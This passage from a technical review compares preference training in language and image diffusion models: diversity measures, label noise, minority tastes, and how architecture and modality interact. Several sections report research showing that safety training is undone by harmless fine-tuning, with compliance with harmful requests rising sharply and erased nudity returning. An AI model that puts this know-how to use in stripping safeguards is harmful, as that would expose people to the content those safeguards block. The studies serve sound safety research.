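Researchers also disagree about whether users can recover the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone, but the only such change in their main experiments was switching off the model's written reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably increased the measured variety. With one such prompt, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then picks one at random according to those probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

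Most of the method's benefit seems to come from asking for a list of answers rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 50 answers to simple questions, Llama 8B covered 88.6% of the possibilities with the plain request and 89.8% when it also had to state probabilities. GPT-4o covered 89.8% and 84.3%, respectively. These results also suggest that models can still produce many alternatives after training.

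### Comparing measures for text and images

Even measures for the same medium can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues also counted distinct n-grams (sequences of one to five words), adjusting for text length. For the Think version's stories, this measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model wrote more similar stories in more varied words. An evaluation based on n-grams alone would have shown a large gain in diversity.

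Image diversity measures also differ in what they detect. LPIPS responds strongly to layout and texture, while DINO features respond more to the subject, so images of the same doctor from many angles can have a high LPIPS distance and a low DINO variance. Both measures can also rise when images have different defects. This matters for Diffusion-DPO in particular, because its known failures include artifacts and false textures. For the corresponding problem in text, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. Image researchers could similarly measure variety only among images that pass an automatic check such as GenEval.

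The share of variety that a model keeps is hard to compare between the two fields because it depends on each scale's practical zero, the distance between two nearly identical outputs. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 kept 34% of its embedding distance, while Flux.1-dev kept 82% of its DINOv2 distance under TreeGRPO, falling from 0.214 to 0.176. If two nearly identical pictures already had a DINOv2 distance of 0.15, Flux.1-dev would have kept only 41% of its usable range. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the threshold of 0.8 is essentially the same point about text.

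Sampling settings also make the two kinds of model harder to compare. Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their language models at a temperature of 0.6, which favors likely words and so reduces variety. Image generators have no temperature in this sense, but most use guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence and also makes images more alike. A given temperature has no equivalent guidance strength.

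Counting types of content would avoid some of these problems. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, then calculated the effective number of comparisons. Researchers could ask both a language model and an image generator for a doctor at work, label the doctor's age and sex and the setting in each output, and calculate the same measure for both models before and after preference training. The result would still depend on the choice of labels, and it would miss a house style such as golden light unless the labels included lighting.

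## Robustness to wrong labels, minority tastes and further training

Robustness means two things in preference training. Training is robust to flawed data if the model still learns what most people prefer when some of the recorded choices are wrong or unusual. The trained behavior is robust to later changes if it survives further training for another purpose. A model can have one kind of robustness without the other. For example, a chatbot trained on flawless labels may refuse every harmful request on release but comply with most of them after a customer fine-tunes it.

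### Flipped labels

Researchers usually test robustness to flawed data by swapping the preferred and dispreferred samples in a random share ε of the pairs. If people choose output A over output B with probability p, A wins in the altered data with probability

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If one output is preferred with probability p = 0.9 and a fraction ε = 0.4 of labels are flipped at random, the labels favor that output with probability p′ = 0.58. DPO's target margin, the log-odds, falls from 2.20 to 0.32, but it stays positive as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. With unlimited data, random flips would therefore shrink a model's preference margins without reversing its rankings. They do more harm when data is limited. Here p′ exceeds one half by 0.08, a fifth of the original 0.4, so detecting the preference equally reliably takes at least 25 times as many pairs.

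In an early test on language models, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*) trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues. They measured how often the implicit reward ranked new pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 63.6% with the original labels, 61.3% with 20% of them flipped and 55.2% with 40% flipped, which eliminated more than 60% of the model's advantage over guessing. Its win rate against the dataset's preferred replies, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 54.4% to 49.0%.

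Their remedy, Dr. DPO, gives a pair less weight if the model disagrees with its label. The weight is proportional to exp(h/β′), where h is the log-probability the model assigns to the recorded choice. With β′ = 1, two pairs with h = −0.1 and h = −1.0 get weights of 1.42 and 0.58, scaled to average 1. Accuracy rose to 58.8% with 40% of the labels flipped, and to 66.2% with the original labels. Wu and colleagues take the second gain as a sign that the original data contain wrong labels. That is plausible, but the rule also reduces the weight of correct labels that the model hasn't learned yet.

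*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on diffusion models, using Pick-a-Pic. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an ImageReward of −0.15 before training. The last column shows the paper's own method, Adaptive-DPO.

| Labels flipped | ImageReward with Diffusion-DPO | Share of its gain kept | ImageReward with Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 100% | 0.43 |
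| 10% | 0.05 | 65% | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 48% | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 32% | 0.31 |

SDXL also lost about half of its gain at 20% flips. Cancellation between correct and flipped labels would explain much of this loss. At the start of training every margin is zero, so flipping a pair exactly reverses its gradient. With 20% of the labels flipped, the average update is 80% − 20% = 60% of its usual size, and with 30% flipped it is 40%. The shares in the table are somewhat lower but fall in a similar way. The wrong labels may mostly have slowed training rather than taught the model the wrong preferences. If so, a longer run on the same flipped data should recover part of the gain.

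The figures for text and images aren't directly comparable. A pair counts as correctly ranked whether the margin is small or large, so slower training affects ranking accuracy less than the quality of generated images.

### Mistakes and minority tastes

Real datasets contain labels that go against the majority for different reasons. For a prompt about the Titanic sinking into a glass of water, one Pick-a-Pic annotator chose the image that was plainly worse in both quality and match to the prompt, which was probably a mistake. Another pair showed a girl who used to be a cat. When Zhang and colleagues showed it to 25 people, 18 preferred the image on the left and 7 preferred the image on the right, which the annotator had also chosen.

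Asking the same annotator again would help to tell a mistake from an unusual taste. A careless annotator may well choose differently the next time. Someone with an unusual taste will probably make the same choice again, and there is no correct label to replace it with. More data reduces the effect of random mistakes, which cancel out over many annotators, but makes a minority taste more visible because the choices of like-minded people add up.

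The Bradley-Terry model uses one reward function for everybody, so an 18-to-7 split in preferences becomes a reward difference of log(18/7) = 0.94, whether the minority labels are mistakes or reflect different tastes. With this difference and β = 0.1, a model that originally made both kinds of image equally often would make the majority's preferred kind more than 99.9% of the time at the DPO optimum.

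Adaptive-DPO looks for unusual labels without any information about who gave them. It compares the model in training with running averages of its earlier versions. For each pair it calculates c, the average probability that these copies assign to the opposite label, and s, the variance of the margin among the copies. Their product u = s × c determines the weight of the pair:

weight = 1 / (1 + ku)

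With k = 10, the setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pair with u = 0.1 counts half. The method also requires larger margins from pairs with low u, but this raised ImageReward only from 0.41 to 0.43.

Because u is the product of the two quantities, it is close to zero whenever the variance is. This happens when all the copies firmly reject a label, so the pair keeps almost its full weight and an obvious mistake could be treated as a good label. In a check with 20% of the labels flipped, the proportion of flipped pairs rose with u, so the score works on average. But it doesn't distinguish mistakes from minority tastes, and Adaptive-DPO reduces the influence of both.

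Zhang and colleagues then trained on the original labels and included Robust-DPO, a loss that other researchers had designed for random flips in language data. With L(m) = −log σ(m) for a margin m, that loss is

[(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss with correct labels. It assumes the same flip rate ε for every pair, while disagreements about taste probably cluster around certain kinds of picture. The table gives ImageReward on prompts from Pick-a-Pic and from HPDv2, a second benchmark:

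| Training | SD 1.5, Pick-a-Pic | SD 1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | −0.12 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Robust-DPO | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Adaptive-DPO | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

The Adaptive-DPO paper calls Robust-DPO's results suboptimal and concludes that existing methods for noisy labels can't solve the problem of minority preferences. Its results support a weaker claim. Robust-DPO beats Diffusion-DPO in every column of the results table, and on SDXL it comes within 0.02 of Adaptive-DPO. It is far behind Adaptive-DPO only on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

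The choice of scorer matters more here than usual, because ImageReward and PickScore were trained on the pooled choices of many people and so mostly measure majority taste. A model that ignores minority labels should score higher on them whether or not it serves its users better. The same objection applies to an experiment that relabeled every pair by a vote among four scorers and the original annotator. The new labels raised Diffusion-DPO's ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.32, but the scorers that voted were also used to evaluate the result.

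A model could instead adapt to each user's taste. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) does this for safety limits by giving the generator a profile of the user, and tests five profiles that range from permissive to restrictive. Z-Image's developers limited DPO to questions with a right answer, which avoids the problem of differing tastes but leaves taste to another stage of training.

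It isn't clear that minority tastes are more common in image data than in text. Zhang and colleagues argue that people judge text by fairly simple criteria, such as length or accuracy, so unusual labels on text are mostly mistakes. This may be true of mathematics problems, but hardly of jokes, poems or advice on a family quarrel. Their evidence for images is also thin, because one pair shown to 25 people can't establish how common minority tastes are. A proper comparison would show the same pairs of texts and of images to many people, and show some pairs twice to the same person. Any disagreement between people beyond each person's own inconsistency would then measure differences in taste.

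### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Companies and hobbyists routinely fine-tune released models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested how this affects a language model that had learned to refuse harmful requests through DPO. Before fine-tuning, their version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, it complied with 67.0% of the test requests. With 5,000 examples, it complied with 67.9%.

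DPO doesn't seem to be the weak point. Two versions of the model that had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning also started at 0%. After the same 100 examples, the version trained on about 10,000 refusals complied with 59.6% of the requests and the version trained on 256 with 85.7%. The DPO model falls between them. (DPO can also weaken refusals during the safety training itself, through likelihood displacement.)

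Guo and colleagues stress that safety suffers much more than general ability, though general ability also fell considerably. The version trained on 256 refusals dropped from 66.5% to 52.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Their evidence is stronger for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a gentler kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them. With LoRA, the same model kept its MMLU score after 100 examples but still complied with 24.5% of the harmful requests.

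Guo and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of the models with supervised refusals and found that the signal for refusing still grew toward the end of the network, but the signal for complying grew larger. Ten examples of refusals were enough to bring compliance back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning. Starting the answer with an apology cut compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% without changing the weights. They conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests, but that this recognition no longer leads to a refusal.

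They also copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the difference between the two signals. This is weak evidence that the difference arose in the final layer. The model computes its next token directly from that layer's activity, so copying it has to carry over nearly the whole difference, wherever in the network it arose.

The choice of harmless examples affects the damage to safety but doesn't explain it. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the version trained on 256 refusals still complied with 54.2% of the harmful requests, compared with 83.0% in the same test when the examples were picked at random. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safety declines more when the new data resemble the data used in the safety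 training.

### Suppressed images that return

Image generators can lose their safety training in a similar way. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, started from a version of Stable Diffusion from which they had removed nudity with ESD. This method trains the model to respond to a prompt for an unwanted concept as if the concept weren't in it. They then fine-tuned the model on harmless pictures of Pokémon and measured the share of unsafe images:

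| Safety training | Later fine-tuning | Unsafe before | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | All weights | 9.2% | 13.6% |
| All weights | LoRA | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.9% | 20.0% |

The model that was safest before fine-tuning became the least safe afterward, but one of the three combinations showed no rise. Nudity returned before the pictures took on the Pokémon style. Kim and colleagues also subtracted the fine-tuning's weight changes from the original model, which then produced less nudity even when prompted for it. The fine-tuning thus seems to have taught the model roughly the opposite of the safety training. Their remedy is to detach the safety LoRA during fine-tuning and reattach it afterward.

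This return has a plausible explanation. Pretraining left the original weights near a minimum of the denoising error, so changing them to suppress one kind of image usually makes the model somewhat worse at denoising all the others. When the model is then trained on new pictures, whatever they show, the easiest way to reduce that error may be to move the weights partly back toward their original values.

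Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) offer a rough check in *SPQR*. They applied eleven safety methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned each resulting model on about 5,000 captioned everyday photographs, and scored how well its safety held up. The scores range from 0.149 for Forget-Me-Not to 0.980 for RECE, but they are useful only as a ranking, because the published formula gives 0.5 to a model whose safety hasn't changed.

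Repairing damaged image quality can explain at most part of the safety lost in fine-tuning. If it were the main cause, the methods that had harmed image quality most should lose the most safety. Some methods fit this pattern. Fine-tuning improved FID by 57 points for AdvUnlearn and 64 for Forget-Me-Not, the two least robust methods, and by only 1.4 points for RECE. But EraseDiff improved by 217 points and tied for third in robustness, while MACE improved by less than 1 point and came seventh.

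FID improved for all eleven methods, so a developer who tracked only image quality would have judged the fine-tuning successful. LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning for six of the methods but more for four, including UCE, which had ranked second under full fine-tuning.

The effect extends beyond nudity. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that celebrities, cartoon characters and objects that researchers had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 came back after fine-tuning on unrelated images. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), raters judged 43 images safe after a safety edit to a Flux model. Further fine-tuning moved 12 of these out of the safe category, though some of the 12 may have been black images or undecided cases rather than unsafe ones.

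Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can bring it close to its original level of harmfulness. They suspect that the usual methods make a model safe only at its exact current weights, not at nearby weights that fine-tuning may reach. Their method, ResAlign, therefore simulates fine-tuning during safety training and penalizes any harmfulness that returns.

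### Safety training with image pairs

All the image methods in these fine-tuning tests, including the eleven in *SPQR*, use concept erasure or model editing. None learns from preference pairs, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference optimization. The closest method is Li and colleagues' safety loss, which raises the denoising error on unwanted images, as Diffusion-DPO does on dispreferred ones, but uses no preferred images.

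Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed *AlignGuard*, earlier called SafetyDPO, one of the preference-based safety methods for images. They had a language model write prompts for 723 harmful concepts and then rewrite each prompt without the harmful part. The image generator produced a picture for each version. For the harmful prompt, Diffusion-DPO treats the safe picture as preferred and the harmful picture as dispreferred. A second loss uses the same two pictures with the harmless prompt, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore prompts. They trained a separate LoRA for each of seven categories, such as violence, and merged the seven into one.

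On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of harmful prompts that led to unsafe images fell from 51% to 7%. On two sets of prompts written by people, it fell from 36% to 11% and from 52% to 16%. ESD, an erasure method, reached 22%, 25% and 21% on the same three sets. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the erasure methods broke down when Liu and colleagues gave them all 723 concepts, so they received only the seven category names.

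In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) make the two pictures even more alike. They add noise to an unsafe image, then remove the noise while steering away from the unwanted content, which keeps most of the composition. In their preliminary experiments, the KL penalty built into DPO wasn't enough to preserve the model's other abilities, so they added a term that keeps the model's prediction for pure noise close to the original model's. Nearly identical pairs can make Diffusion-DPO raise the denoising error on both images, which may be one reason the penalty fell short.

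Liu and colleagues tested *AlignGuard* mainly on new prompts and on prompts designed to get around its safety training. Their main experiments don't include harmless fine-tuning, the test in which the DPO-trained language model failed. The result for LoRA followed by LoRA is a reason for caution because *AlignGuard* also stores its safety training in a LoRA, although ESD trains its LoRA with a different loss.

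### Refusing and drawing something else

A language model can answer thousands of different harmful requests with the same short refusal. An image generator has to return a picture, so its safety training must teach it what to draw instead. That substitute has to vary with the prompt, because one that suits a violent street scene is of little use for a prompt about self-harm.

Liu and colleagues tested two images that developers could use as a refusal. With a plain black image as the preferred sample for every harmful prompt, 21% of the outputs were still unsafe, and FID on harmless prompts rose from 70 to 85. With a warning sign instead, 16% were unsafe and FID hardly changed. With the matched safe picture, 7% were unsafe.

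This result doesn't prove that image generators can't learn to refuse. The warning image was an unsafe picture with the sign placed on top, so the preferred sample still contained some of what the model was supposed to avoid. A black image differs from the dispreferred picture in every respect, so the pair doesn't show which part was harmful. It is also far from anything the model normally generates, and Diffusion-DPO tends to change models only a little.

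Part of the fragility probably has the same cause in diffusion models and language models. Safety training leaves much of the original ability in place, and harmless fine-tuning data contain no examples of the safe behavior, so nothing in the new loss preserves that behavior. Kim and colleagues report that erased content returns more strongly when the new pictures resemble it, and Hsiung and colleagues found much the same for text.

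The details may well differ between language and diffusion models. A language model's refusal depends heavily on the first few words of its answer, and every example in a set like Alpaca shows a model starting to do what the user asked. A hundred such examples train the response that competes with refusing. Pokémon pictures don't similarly train a diffusion model to produce nudity, so drift back toward the original weights seems a better explanation in that case. It would also fit the fact that nudity returns before the new style appears.

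Two experiments could separate these explanations. One would fine-tune the refusing language model on harmless text that contains no requests or answers. If the model kept refusing after that but not after fine-tuning on Alpaca, practice in complying would be the main cause of the loss. The other would fine-tune an *AlignGuard* model on harmless pictures and then try to restore its safety with ten image pairs. Ten refusals were enough to restore the language model's safety, but they all taught the same response, while each image pair shows a substitute for only one kind of scene.

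## Telling the effect of architecture from the effect of modality

Nearly every comparison between the two fields changes two things at once. Text becomes images, and an exact likelihood becomes a bound. If preference training damages Stable Diffusion in a way that it doesn't damage Llama, the cause could be the diffusion process, or it could be something about pictures and how people judge them. Two less common kinds of model help to separate these explanations, because some models generate images one token at a time and others write text by diffusion:

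| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Pythia, Llama, Olmo | Janus-Pro, LlamaGen |
| Diffusion | LLaDA, Dream | Stable Diffusion, Flux |

### How to read the four combinations

It is best to decide what each pattern of results would mean before looking at them. If all four kinds of model have a problem, it probably comes from the preference objective, which is the main thing they share. If only the two kinds of diffusion model have it, the likelihood substitute is the obvious cause to suspect. If only the two kinds of image model have it, that suggests the cause is the image data or the reward models that score images.

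A problem that only diffusion image models have is harder to interpret. Autoregressive image models and masked diffusion language models both use a softmax to choose from a fixed set of tokens, while diffusion image models learn from squared errors between continuous numbers. The problem could therefore come from the squared error, which can grow without limit, rather than from the likelihood bound or from images as such. Masked diffusion over image tokens would separate these causes. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* mentions one such model, Show-o, but its experiments use only Janus-Pro.

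### DPO and GRPO on an autoregressive image model

The researchers trained Janus-Pro on about 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of long descriptions with several objects and relationships. For DPO, they generated four images per prompt and used a reward model to choose the best and worst as the pair. GRPO also used groups of four. With HPS as the reward, each method took about three GPU-hours. Janus-Pro gives exact token probabilities, so the ordinary DPO loss for language models works unchanged.

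They tested the trained models on T2I-CompBench itself and on GenEval, whose short prompts follow a template and differ from the training prompts. The rewards were HPS, ImageReward, UnifiedReward, a vision-language model fine-tuned as a judge, and T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools:

| Reward used in training | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
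| None | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 53.1 | 55.1 | not given | not given |
| T2I-CompBench's own tools | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 |

DPO did better than GRPO on T2I-CompBench with every reward, by 5.0 points on average. One reward used the benchmark's own tools, which is close to training on the test, but DPO still leads by 4.3 points excluding that reward. On GenEval, GRPO did better with all four rewards, and two of the DPO models scored below the original model.

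DPO may have moved the model further than GRPO did, which would explain both results by raising scores on familiar prompts and lowering performance elsewhere. The two methods used similar computing time, but that is little evidence of how far each moved the model. For an autoregressive model, the researchers could have used exact probabilities to estimate the KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did for text, and compared the methods at equal distance. The GenEval result also depends on the amount of data. With HPS as the reward and three times as many prompts, DPO scored 79.3 and GRPO 78.2, which reverses the order.

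*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* concludes that DPO is more sensitive than GRPO to the choice of reward model. On GenEval, DPO's scores span 2.7 points and GRPO's span 1.8. On T2I-CompBench, GRPO's span is wider across all five rewards (5.1 points against 3.9), but DPO's is wider without the fine-tuned judge. These results are only slight evidence for the conclusion because they cover so few rewards.

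On GenEval, all four DPO models got better at giving two objects separate colors and worse at placing one object relative to another. SDXL, a diffusion model, changed in the same two directions after Diffusion-DPO, though only slightly. One possible common cause is that image preferences favor vivid, correct colors over layout. But GRPO with the same four rewards improved Janus-Pro's position scores, so the rewards can't be the whole explanation.

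Stronger contrasts between the two images in a pair helped only up to a point. When the researchers used HPS as the reward to pick the best and worst of 8 images, DPO's score rose from 53.9 to 55.2 on T2I-CompBench and from 77.3 to 79.2 on GenEval. With 16 images, the scores dropped to 52.9 and 75.3. This looks like overoptimization, because the best of 16 is more likely to be an image that HPS overrates. To confirm it, the researchers would have to show that the HPS score kept rising.

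Training also achieved only part of the improvement possible with the reward models. Without training, using a reward model to pick the best of four images for each GenEval prompt gave a score of 82.1 with HPS, 82.4 with ImageReward and 84.5 with UnifiedReward. All three scores were higher than those of every trained model in the study, though this method required generating four images for each one kept.

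### The divergence penalty on autoregressive images

Chiang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training*, tested whether the kind of penalty for leaving the reference model affects quality and variety. They trained Janus-7B and LlamaGen with GRPO and HPS. For each image token, they computed w, its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, and adjusted its advantage A to

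A − η f′(w)

where η sets the strength of the penalty. The function f′(w) is log w + 1 for the reverse KL divergence and −1/w for the forward one. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two, it is log(2w/(1+w)).

At w = 1, where the models agree, these functions equal 1, −1 and 0. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the Jensen-Shannon penalty is the most balanced, because it neither rewards nor penalizes every token by a constant amount. But a constant doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all possible tokens can't rise at once, so the constant's effects cancel on average and add only noise.

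The strength of the penalty near the reference model depends on how quickly f′ changes with w. Between w = 0.9 and w = 1.1, f′ rises by 0.20 for both KL divergences and by 0.10 for Jensen-Shannon. If η was the same in all runs, as the setup implies, the Jensen-Shannon penalty was half as strong there as the KL penalties. That alone could explain the slightly higher rewards with Jensen-Shannon. On Janus-7B, for instance, ImageReward on one set of prompts was 0.837 with Jensen-Shannon, 0.833 with forward KL and 0.815 with reverse KL.

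The diversity results go against the usual theory that the forward KL divergence protects variety. LlamaGen's images had the highest LPIPS distance on all three sets of prompts when the model was trained with the reverse divergence. On Janus-7B, the distances under the three penalties differed by less than 0.01. Chiang and colleagues compare only trained models, so their figures don't measure how much variety training removed. But the results suggest that the direction of the KL divergence predicts variety no better for autoregressive image models than it did for Flux.

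### Preference training for diffusion language models

*LLaDA 1.5* analyzes the noise in ELBO estimates and also measures how much that noise hurts performance in practice. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs and tested it on nine benchmarks, six of which appear below. GSM8K contains school math problems, GPQA science questions and HumanEval programming tasks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and Arena-Hard compares its answers with another model's.

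| Benchmark | LLaDA before DPO | DPO, one sample per ELBO | DPO, eight samples per ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| MATH | 42.2 | 41.7 | 42.6 |
| GPQA | 33.3 | 34.3 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| IFEval | 62.2 | 63.9 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.0 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

With eight samples, all nine scores improved. The middle column is closest to how image models are usually trained, with one noise level per pair. Six of the nine scores improved there, but GSM8K gained 1.5 points instead of 4.7. A noisy substitute for the likelihood therefore loses much of the benefit without badly damaging the model. If this carries over to images, sampling noise probably doesn't cause the visible damage that Diffusion-DPO sometimes does, though it could be one reason its gains are small.

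Some of these gains may come from imitation rather than from comparing answers, because Zhu and colleagues replaced some responses in their data with outputs from more advanced models. A control that fine-tunes LLaDA on the preferred answers alone would show how much of the improvement is imitation. In image research, fine-tuning on the preferred images alone outperformed Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

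*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO at a much larger scale, to diffusion language models with 16 and 100 billion parameters. The training used 1.5 million preference pairs covering general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, with a single sample for each ELBO estimate and a β of 0.1. The finished models perform about as well as autoregressive models of similar size. The larger one has an average score of 73.2, compared with 73.6 for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. However, those averages reflect the whole training process, and the main results don't isolate the effect of DPO.

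In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) developed ELBO-KTO, which doesn't need pairs. Each answer only has a label, desirable or undesirable. Let r be the trained model's ELBO for an answer minus the reference model's, and b the average of r over the current batch. The loss for one answer is

λ [1 − σ(β s (r − b))]

where s is +1 for a desirable answer and −1 for an undesirable one, and λ weights the two classes. Training thus raises the ELBO of good answers above the batch average and pushes that of bad ones below it.

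An AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to LLaDA's in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on another, counting each tie as half a win. LLaDA 1.5 scored 57.2% and 60.3% on the same prompts. Jindal and colleagues suggest that well-chosen data may matter more than having many pairs. However, their training data came from the same sources as the test prompts, while LLaDA 1.5's came from a different mix.

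Subtracting the average b added 5 to 9 percentage points to the win rate. Jindal and colleagues also removed part of the data from one class while keeping the two classes' total weights equal. Removing desirable answers hurt much more than removing undesirable ones. This resembles the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where good images accounted for most of the improvement. The similarity is one of the few hints that the two kinds of diffusion model respond alike to their data, but the original work on KTO reported the same asymmetry, so it may have nothing to do with diffusion.

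### Why β is 0.1 for text and 2,500 for images

LLaDA2.0 and Diffusion-DPO both replace log-likelihoods with quantities derived from an ELBO, but their coefficients differ by a factor of 25,000. Most of this difference comes from how each loss combines its terms. LLaDA2.0 sums log-probabilities over the masked tokens and scales the sum to represent the whole answer. The result is in the same units as an autoregressive model's log-probability, so a coefficient that suits ordinary DPO can also work for LLaDA2.0.

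Suppose the preferred and dispreferred answers are both 200 tokens long. If training raises the average log-probability per token by 0.05 on the preferred answer and lowers it by 0.05 on the dispreferred one, the summed margin is 20 before multiplying by β. With β = 0.1, the argument of the sigmoid is 2 and the loss is 0.13. If the loss used averages over tokens, the margin would be only 0.1, and β would have to be 20 to give the same loss.

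Image losses average the errors over the numbers in each image, so the coefficient of 2,500 is equivalent to only about 0.15 on summed errors for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 0.04 for SDXL, which works on 65,536 numbers per image.

The two kinds of training don't necessarily hold a model equally close to its reference, even though 0.15 is close to 0.1. One coefficient multiplies log-probabilities, while the other multiplies squared errors, usually without the noise-level weights that would turn them into log-probabilities. Learning rates also differ: Jindal and colleagues used up to 5 × 10^(−6), hundreds of times the rate in many Diffusion-DPO runs. When they doubled β from 0.1 to 0.2 at the same learning rate, the win rate changed only from 65.9% to 64.7%. Kang and colleagues, working on images, also saw almost no effect from a large change in β.

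The one real difference between summing and averaging is how they treat outputs of different sizes. Images from a given model are usually all the same size, so averaging only rescales β. A language model's answers vary in length, and summing lets a long answer accumulate a larger margin than a short one with the same change per token.

This becomes a serious problem in online training, as Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*. Their method, ESPO, applies GRPO to a whole answer and estimates the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one as the exponential of the ELBO difference. If 256 tokens each add 0.05 to the difference, the ratio is e^12.8, or about 360,000. ESPO therefore divides the difference by the answer's length, which gives a ratio of 1.05. They also had to replace the usual estimate of the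 KL penalty, which contains a similar exponential, with half the squared ELBO difference. With these changes, LLaDA's average accuracy on Sudoku rose from 15.7% to 86.0%.

### Variety in diffusion text

*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) proposes that diffusion language models can lose variety in a way that autoregressive models can't, which it calls trajectory locking. A diffusion language model can reach the same answer by many paths, because it can fill in the tokens in different orders. The reward depends only on the finished answer, so it is the same for every path. But training strengthens only the paths it happens to sample, which makes them more likely to be sampled again.

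They prove that the variety of answers can't exceed the variety of paths, but this bound is of little practical use because the number of paths is enormous. A 20-token answer can be generated in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and a model could lose most of them and still produce every answer it produced before. The argument also fits ESPO imperfectly, because ESPO uses the ELBO, which for a given answer probability is highest when all orders are equally likely. Raising the ELBO of good answers should therefore work against locking.

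To test whether ESPO training reduced variety, the researchers had an AI judge compare sets of 16 responses from LLaDA before and after the training. The judge looked for different solution methods and ignored wording. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it found the original model more varied on 44.2% of problems and the ESPO model more varied on 14.5%. Among correct solutions, the difference almost disappeared, at 34.0% against 31.1%. On the math problems of MATH-500, the two models were about equally varied, both across all responses and among correct ones.

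Most of the variety lost on programming problems was thus in failed attempts. Karouzos and colleagues likewise found that most of the variety autoregressive models lost on programming tasks was in wrong answers. This suggests that rewarding correct answers reduces variety in a similar way in both kinds of language model. We can infer little from either result about training on human preferences, which don't come with a correct answer.

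TraFL, a method proposed by Ahmadi and colleagues, trains the model toward the reward-tilted distribution from the derivation of DPO. The trained model's correct solutions were more varied than the original model's on 31.2% of the programming problems and less varied on 19.3%. However, the trained model also solved more problems, and the comparison doesn't equalize the number of correct solutions. A model with ten correct solutions out of 16 has more chances to show different methods than one with three.

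### When a refusal takes hold

Safety training offers another way to separate the effect of architecture from that of subject matter. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that in autoregressive models, such training often changes mainly the opening of an answer, so once a model has begun to comply, little in the training stops it from continuing. The training method affects how far into the answer the change extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and the 100th token, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version that organizes the training in stages.

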